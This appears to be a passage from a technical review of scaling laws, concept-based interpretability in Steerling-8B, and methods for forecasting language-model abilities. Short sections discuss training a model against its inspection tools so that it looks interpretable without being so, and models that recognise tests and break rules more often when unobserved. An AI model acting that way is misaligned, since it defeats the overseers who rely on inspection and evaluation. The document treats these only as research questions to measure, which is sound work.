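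The trends aren't trivial, however, because being a training loss was not enough to produce a smooth trend. Before the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero, straight-line fits of diffusion models' concept and independence losses against the logarithm of compute had $R^2$ values of only 0.01 and 0.14, respectively. After that phase, the values were 0.65 and 0.80. The final phase also changes the module, which starts to rely on its own concept predictions and keeps only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each token.

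Alignment looks like the best answer to the objection, because no term in the pretraining objective rewards a match between a concept's name and the tokens its vector promotes. But the prediction loss may reward it indirectly. Suppose teacher forcing adds the correct concept vector $K_c$ to the state that enters the unembedding, and dropout removes the residual that could cancel it. If $p_v$ is the predicted probability of token $v$, the prediction loss on the true token $y$ pushes $K_c$ in the direction

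$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}}{\partial K_c} = W_y-\sum_v p_vW_v.$$

Over many passages about publishing, this moves the publishing vector towards tokens that occur in them more often than the model predicts, which are the tokens the alignment judge checks for. An experiment supports this explanation. When Madsen and colleagues let teacher forcing for the known concepts fall to zero during pretraining, alignment stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7, while predictions hardly changed.

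Ordinary models trained on the same data would provide a control. Guide Labs already has such models, trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, about a third of the largest budget for models with the concept module. Researchers could freeze them, fit a concept module to their hidden states and compute the same four metrics. If the scores improved with size as fast as they do in the jointly trained models, the trend would mostly reflect a better description of representations that form without the objective. Faster improvement in the jointly trained models would show that the objective changes how representations scale.

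### When the measure becomes the target

In a LessWrong comment on the release of *Steerling-8B*, a user objected that training on concept labels could make a model appear interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The user called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may pass inspection without having the property the tool was meant to detect.

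The comment offers an argument but no test, and the module's design partly addresses that argument. A concept's vector is one term in the sum that produces the token scores, so changing the concept's activation while holding the other terms fixed changes those scores by a known amount. But the split happens after the last layer, so it describes the final hidden state without explaining how the earlier layers produced it.

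A concept's name can also become misleading while its score stays good. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept loss measures only whether the activation agrees with the passage's label. If the extra information improves predictions, training favors keeping it, and a person reading the concept's name would not know it was there.

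The company's steering tests revealed a failure that did not show up in the four metrics. Steering adds a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model writes, which should make the text express that concept. Steerling-8B ended pretraining with a concept contribution of 0.85 and an alignment of 3.73, but in tests on a late checkpoint, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Steering also made the text less fluent. On a combined score for concept and quality, with a maximum of 2, steering scored 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16.

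Madsen and colleagues responded by training the model to react to steering. They added the vector of concept $c$ at a set of positions $I$ where the text expresses that concept, and used two further losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log k_{c,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\log\sum_{y\in S_c}p_t(y).$$

Here $S_c$ is a set of tokens unusually common in passages about the concept, and $p_t(y)$ is the predicted probability of token $y$ at position $t$. The respond loss trains the module to detect the added concept, and the express loss raises the probability of words associated with it. In a comparison of two runs on 10 billion tokens, adding these losses raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19, and the results on five standard benchmarks changed little.

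This is a useful result for an objective that directly shapes the response to an internal change, but some of the available tests are no longer independent of the training. The respond loss rewards a concept's activation after steering, so that activation is no longer independent evidence that the model uses the concept. The express loss similarly trains concept vectors to promote characteristic words, which is close to what alignment measures. Guide Labs compares its forecast with an alignment of 3.77 from a model that had received this training, but the small models used for the fit had not. Judging the generated text is a better test, though a judge may still reward characteristic words more than a real change of subject.

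Other designs build in interpretability differently. PRISM, a 2026 design cited by Madsen and colleagues, forms each prediction from a sparse mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Madsen and colleagues note that such designs have so far operated at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

### Encouraging superposition instead

The theory that strong superposition lowers the loss suggests a different training goal: give as many features as possible a vector of their own, and accept that the vectors overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore did this in their toy model by changing the weight-decay step of the optimizer. Let $r$ be the length of a feature's vector, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the weight-decay setting. Apart from the ordinary gradient, each step changes the length as follows:

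$$r \leftarrow (1-\eta\gamma)\,r \quad (\gamma\geq0), \qquad r \leftarrow r+\eta|\gamma|(1-r) \quad (\gamma<0).$$

Liu, Liu and Gore measured the fraction of features with vectors longer than 0.5 in models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. As they lowered $\gamma$ from positive to negative values, this fraction rose smoothly from about the ratio of dimensions to features to nearly 1, for a range of feature frequencies.

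nGPT, a transformer design that researchers at NVIDIA introduced in 2024, applies a related constraint to a language model. It keeps token vectors, hidden states and the vectors that make up its weight matrices at length 1. Its developers reported faster training than with an ordinary transformer, but this doesn't show that superposition was responsible. The constraint affects every layer and changes how far each update moves the network. And the ordinary language models that Liu, Liu and Gore measured already gave every token a vector of nonzero length, so there was no missing token for the constraint to restore. Any benefit from greater superposition would have to come from other features. A cleaner test would constrain only the token vectors, at several widths, and measure both their overlap and the loss.

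The two approaches are less opposed than they seem. Madsen and colleagues write that the concept module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. This makes the vectors easy to find, but 33,732 vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other in Steerling-8B's 4,096 dimensions. If they have unit length, their mean squared overlap is at least 0.00021, compared with 0.00024 for random vectors.

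The discovered concepts are much more crowded. Steerling-8B saves memory by computing their vectors as the product of two smaller matrices, which confines all 101,196 vectors to a 256-dimensional subspace. Their mean squared overlap, after scaling each vector to length 1, is therefore at least 0.0039, about 16 times the value for random vectors in the full space. Steerling-8B also exempts its token vectors from weight decay, which is part of what a supporter of superposition would recommend.

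The independence loss doesn't forbid overlap either, because it penalises correlation across text rather than similar directions. Two similar vectors may incur no penalty if their activations vary independently. The loss does penalise concepts that usually appear together, even if their vectors are perpendicular, and many useful features of language are correlated. If "France" is a known concept and Paris is a discovered one, the loss pushes the discovered concept to represent only what mentions of France don't already predict, which may be harder to name than Paris itself.

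The conflict becomes direct when someone wants to change one concept without affecting others. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution to the token scores, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose because their vectors pointed partly away from the concept's vector. The researchers solved this by allowing the subtraction only to lower scores. An objective that instead forced all concept vectors to be perpendicular could keep no more concepts than there are dimensions. In the toy model of superposition, leaving out the remaining features gives a higher loss than representing them with some interference.

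An experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a first indication of the trade-off. Madsen and colleagues compared discovered concepts confined to 256 dimensions with ones that could use the full width of 2,304. Prediction loss and alignment were about the same, but concept contribution was about 0.80 with the restriction and 0.90 without it. Overlap could explain the lower value, but so could the fact that a 256-dimensional subspace can't reproduce everything in a wider hidden state. Varying the number of discovered concepts while keeping their subspace fixed would help separate these explanations. The company did compare three and five discovered concepts per known one, and found no measurable difference in concept contribution.

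## What internal measurements could add to a loss law

Because the loss is an average, it is a poor measure of any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. A model that raises the probability of those answers from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers its loss on them by 2.2 nats, but its average loss by only 0.0002. The best forecasts of loss have errors many times larger than that.

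Two models can also have the same average loss but give very different probabilities to individual tokens. A model that gives every true token a probability of 0.37 has a loss of about 1 nat, and so does one that gives half of them 0.90 and the other half 0.15. If the answers to a test all come from the easier half, the second model will do much better on it. An internal measurement could improve a forecast if it recovers some of the information lost in the average and nothing computed from the model's outputs recovers it equally well.

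### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual forecast of task accuracy has two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss $L$ of a planned model, then a logistic curve fitted to smaller models converts the loss into accuracy:

$$y = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_{1/2})}}+b.$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, $a$ is the total rise above it, and $L_{1/2}$ is the loss at which half of that rise has happened. The steepness $k$ is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a variant that first predicts the loss on the task itself, then converts it into accuracy.

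For example, on a test with four options per question and with $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.6$, $k = -10$ and $L_{1/2} = 2.6$, accuracy would be 0.26 at a loss of 3.0 nats, 0.55 at 2.6 and 0.84 at 2.2. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error near chance is about 0.014, so the test could not distinguish a model with a loss of 3.0 from one that guesses. If all the small models score near chance, they provide almost no information about the rest of the curve. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) also notes that accuracy may not rise above chance until the loss falls to a certain level. Near the midpoint, accuracy is instead highly sensitive to loss, and an error of 0.03 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

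*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts the benchmark accuracy of large models from small models whose scores are still flat near zero. The small models can answer some questions when given hints, and their accuracy varies smoothly with the amount of help. The method fits one law to model size and hint level, then sets the hint level to zero to predict how accurate larger models will be without hints. The models used for the fit took 5,600 times less compute than the largest model whose accuracy was predicted.

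Other failures come from tasks that don't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, accuracy improved smoothly and followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. A logistic curve could fit some of the jumps afterwards, so 39 percent is not the success rate of logistic forecasts. But researchers can seldom tell from small models where a jump will occur.

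The relation between loss and accuracy also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama. With C4 as the validation text, both groups followed the same curve of accuracy against loss on HellaSwag. With program code as the validation text, the models trained on C4 had much higher accuracy for a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering task, changing the validation text reversed which training corpus looked better.

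Some recent results give more support to loss as a predictor of task performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve of validation loss against average accuracy over five tasks. An average can hide tasks where accuracy does not follow loss so regularly, but *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low prediction errors on 14 separate benchmarks, using validation losses as predictors.

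*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a stronger principle from earlier work, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size, architecture and hyperparameters differ. If this were exactly true, then once the loss was known, internal measurements could not improve a forecast of abilities for models trained on the same corpus. They could help only with comparisons between corpora, or with properties that ability tests don't measure.

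### Forecasts from token-level losses

A model's outputs contain much more information than their average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu to forecast the accuracy of language models. Its inputs are the probabilities a language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of validation text and the model's past accuracy on a task. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The runs covered 24 corpora, and accuracy was measured on 66 tasks.

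NeuNeu received the accuracies from the first 20 percent of a new run and forecast the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss instead of a forecast. NeuNeu also predicted which of two training configurations would end with the higher accuracy, and was right 76.6 percent of the time. The test runs included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. On these, the logistic curves' error was about four times as high as on familiar models trained with a new seed.

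To find out where the improvement came from, Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with less information. They published the errors on nine benchmarks and the average over the MMLU tasks. The means of these ten values are:

| Forecaster | Information about the loss | Mean error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | True future average | 3.6 |
| Neural network | Past average probabilities | 2.8 |
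| Neural network | None | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu | Individual token probabilities | 1.8 |

Most of the gain over logistic curves therefore came from the record of past accuracy and the more flexible forecaster. Token probabilities reduced the remaining error by about 15 percent, while average probabilities increased it. An internal observable should improve on a forecaster that already has the accuracy record and the token probabilities, since both are easy to collect. Beating only the logistic curve would be little evidence that the observable adds anything. NeuNeu requires the first fifth of the large training run, so it can't replace a forecast made before training begins.

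### Forecasts from benchmark scores

Scores on existing benchmarks are a second output-based rival. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, a 2024 paper, describe each model $m$ by a short list of capability scores, $S_m$. For a model from family $f$ trained with compute $C_m$, they assume that

$$\log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,$$

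where $E_m$ is the error rate on the task to be forecast. Each family converts compute into capability at its own rate, but the link from capability to the task is the same for all. Models from many families can therefore contribute to one fit. Ruan and colleagues collected eight benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three combinations of the scores accounted for about 97 percent of the variation.

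They fitted the law to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, using tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps in ability. The table gives root-mean-square errors in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Questions in Persian | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.25 | 0.11 |
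| Two-digit multiplication | 0.35 | 0.10 |

They also registered their forecasts in May 2024 and report that these remained accurate when checked that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. However, these forecasts use the stronger model's own benchmark scores. Forecasting a model before it exists would require extrapolating those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues accept that the method mainly suits questions about finished models, such as how much a new prompting technique will help. An internal observable measured on a finished model has the same limitation.

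### Geometry as an early sign of new abilities

Internal measurements would have a clear advantage if they changed before an ability showed in the outputs. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared five measurements in the networks whose RankMe on modular arithmetic fell to about 2.0 at every size. Only RankMe used activations. Billa computed it separately for each task from the singular values of the final-layer activations, so its values are not directly comparable with ranks computed from eigenvalues.

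The other four depend on how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$, the vector that shows how the loss changes with each weight. The empirical Fisher information matrix is the average of $g_ig_i^{\top}$ over examples. Its effective rank estimates how many independent directions the examples push the weights in. The rank of the gradient covariance estimates the same kind of diversity from batch gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalues measure the sharpest curvature around the current weights.

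The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a minimum. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, for small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, these weights fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, they fill a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The coefficient therefore counts effective parameters. A weight that affects the loss quadratically adds $1/2$, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. Billa estimated the coefficient by taking small random steps around the current weights and recording the average rise in loss.

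The experiment used five transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. An ability counted as having emerged once accuracy stayed above 10 percent for five consecutive checkpoints, which gave 120 events. A measurement counted as an early sign if its changes correlated best with later changes in performance. For the smallest network, the results were:

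| Measurement | Cases in which it changed first | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 86% | 1 second |
| Fisher effective rank | About 62% | 85 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | About 50% | 15 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient | 0% | 11 seconds |

The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as behaviour in 23 of 24 cases and after behaviour in the other case. Billa notes that an earlier study found that it changed before behaviour, and suggests that learning many tasks at once may explain the difference.

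RankMe's median lead in the smallest network was about 700 training steps, which is short compared with the roughly 44,500 steps that multiplication of middle difficulty took to emerge. The share of cases with a lead also fell as networks grew, to 25 percent at 25 million parameters. Billa attributes the decline to easy tasks, which larger networks learn during the initial collapse of RankMe, and reports a lead in 75 percent of cases on hard tasks at that size. The two figures are difficult to reconcile if half of the tasks are hard, because the hard tasks alone would then bring the overall share to at least 37.5 percent.

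A measurement that changes before an ability emerges may not predict when the ability will emerge. Early RankMe values correlated with the order in which tasks emerged, at 0.57 to 0.90 depending on network size. But this mostly reflected the difference between easy and hard tasks, which was obvious from the tasks themselves. Among pairs of easy tasks, RankMe predicted the right order only 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among pairs of hard tasks it was right 78 percent of the time, largely because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest. When two tasks emerged in a different order in networks of different sizes, RankMe predicted the switch in 26 percent of cases.

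The lead also did not carry over to language models. In Pythia-160M, RankMe changed after behaviour, and in Pythia-410M the results were mixed. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic is known to change abruptly. Some sets of test prompts had as few as 16 examples, so noise may have hidden a weak signal. Billa presents the work as a description of how abilities emerge, not as a prediction tool.

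Chance may limit any forecast of timing made before training. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the same ability appears at different times in models that differ only in their initial weights, although larger models acquire abilities earlier and more often. A good forecast for a planned model should therefore give probabilities for ranges of training steps rather than predict a single step. The paper also finds that an ability appears when the model learns to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Copying the learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can produce the ability there, so the patterns are part of the cause. Measuring these patterns during training may show that an ability has arrived, but it gives no advance warning if the patterns form at the same moment as the ability.

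Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, obtained better predictions from a more specific internal measurement. For each of 91 simple tasks, they averaged a model's activations over prompts that it answered correctly to get one vector, called a function vector. Some tasks combined others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. The researchers predicted the learning curve of each held-out combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. In nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, the average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was 0.68 to 0.84.

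These predictions are for a new task in the same model, not for a larger model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks to predict the combined ones, the mean error in accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.24. The method also needs prompts that the model can already answer, so it can't produce a vector for an ability that has not yet appeared. The main results include no comparison with a forecast from loss alone. Here too, there is a strong alternative that uses only model outputs. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, so someone could predict the order in a new model from the order in an old one without looking inside either.

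### Choosing width and depth

A developer can choose a network's shape by training small models of several shapes and comparing their losses. Liu's recommended ratio of width to depth comes from a fit to loss and needs no internal measurement. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also used loss to decide where a transformer should normalise its activations. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked the laws on models with up to 268 million, and concluded that normalising before each attention and feed-forward step works better as models grow.

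An internal measurement could still help with choices that hardly affect the loss, such as the ratio of width to depth within a broad range. It might predict which shape will adapt better to new tasks. Jha and Reagen proposed using effective rank to choose the inner width of feed-forward layers, but their exponents depend on the optimizer, so a general rule is unlikely. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) provides some theory for a simplified setting in which pretraining produces a representation and a linear readout then learns a new task from it. In that setting, whether a smaller representation generalises better depends partly on how much data each stage has. This supports the idea that the best width depends on the later task as well as on the pretraining loss. Testing this idea in language models would require fine-tuning networks that have different shapes but equal pretraining loss,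 then measuring their accuracy on new tasks.

### Properties that loss does not express

Internal measurements might be most useful for properties that cannot be scored against a correct next token, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A developer could know the model's exact loss on ordinary text and still not know whether the model behaves differently when tested. Methods that rely on outputs are also weaker here, because a model that recognises a test could change the answers researchers would use to detect that recognition.

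The evidence for such forecasts is poor so far, because probe scores for evaluation awareness rise with size in some model families and fall or stay flat in others. Successfully forecasting a probe score would also show only that one internal measurement can be predicted from another. A better target would be a change in behaviour, such as how much more often a model breaks a rule when signs of a test are removed from the prompt. Researchers could measure this difference in small models, then test whether a probe score improves the forecast for a larger one.

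### An experiment to measure the added value

The decisive experiment compares two forecasters that differ only in whether they receive the internal observable. Let $y$ be accuracy on a task, or the rate of some behaviour, and let $z$ be the observable. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{y_A}{1-y_A} = c_0+c_1\log N+c_2\log D+c_3L,$$

$$\log\frac{y_B}{1-y_B} = c_0'+c_1'\log N+c_2'\log D+c_3'L+c_4'z.$$

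Researchers would fit both to the same small models, then forecast larger models left out of both fits. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the average errors on the larger models, the gain from the observable is $1-e_B/e_A$.

The two forecasts should use equally current information. To make a forecast before training the large model, researchers would have to extrapolate both $L$ and $z$ from the small models. If they instead measure $z$ at a checkpoint 20 percent of the way through the large run, they should measure $L$ there too.

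The small models should include some with similar losses but different shapes, training corpora or optimizers, since $z$ may add no information within a single family. All of them need carefully tuned hyperparameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could not see the scaling law for loss at all when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. With poor tuning, the observable might only identify badly trained models.

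A handful of models would not be enough. If $z$ is pure noise, including it still makes the forecasts worse, because the fit has one more coefficient to estimate. For an ordinary linear fit with normally distributed variables and $n$ models, going from three predictors to four multiplies the expected squared error on new models by

$$\frac{n-5}{n-6}.$$

This is an increase of 17 percent with 12 models and 3 percent with 40, and it would usually be larger when extrapolating to larger models. A useful observable has to more than offset this increase. Repeating the fit with $z$ shuffled among the models would show whether an apparent gain comes from chance, and repeating it with $z$ measured in untrained networks would show whether the gain comes from architecture alone. Comparing two more forecasters, both with token-level losses and benchmark scores but only one with $z$, would test whether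 the observable adds anything to the outputs.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, though the literature is large and one could easily exist. Several studies have tested parts of it. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares models with the same pretraining loss on simplified datasets, and finds that those in flatter regions of the loss did better on later tasks. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compares 25 language models that differ only in their random seed, and reports correlations between the structure of their representations and their scores after fine-tuning. Neither paper's result forecasts how larger models will behave.

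The closest test is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets at Baseten, an AI company. Flatness, measured by the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, did not reliably help to rank models with the same loss by the quality of their answers. But the test ranked fine-tuned models and did not make forecasts for larger pretrained ones. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models of molecules, where neither the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues nor one other measurement was a dependable guide across tasks.

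Researchers could start testing internal measurements with few resources by building on NeuNeu's design. Hu and colleagues have already compared forecasters with and without token-level losses, and tested them on models larger than any in the forecasters' training data. The training runs they used are public, so other researchers could compute RankMe or a similar observable at each checkpoint, add it to NeuNeu's inputs and see whether the error falls below 1.99 percentage points.
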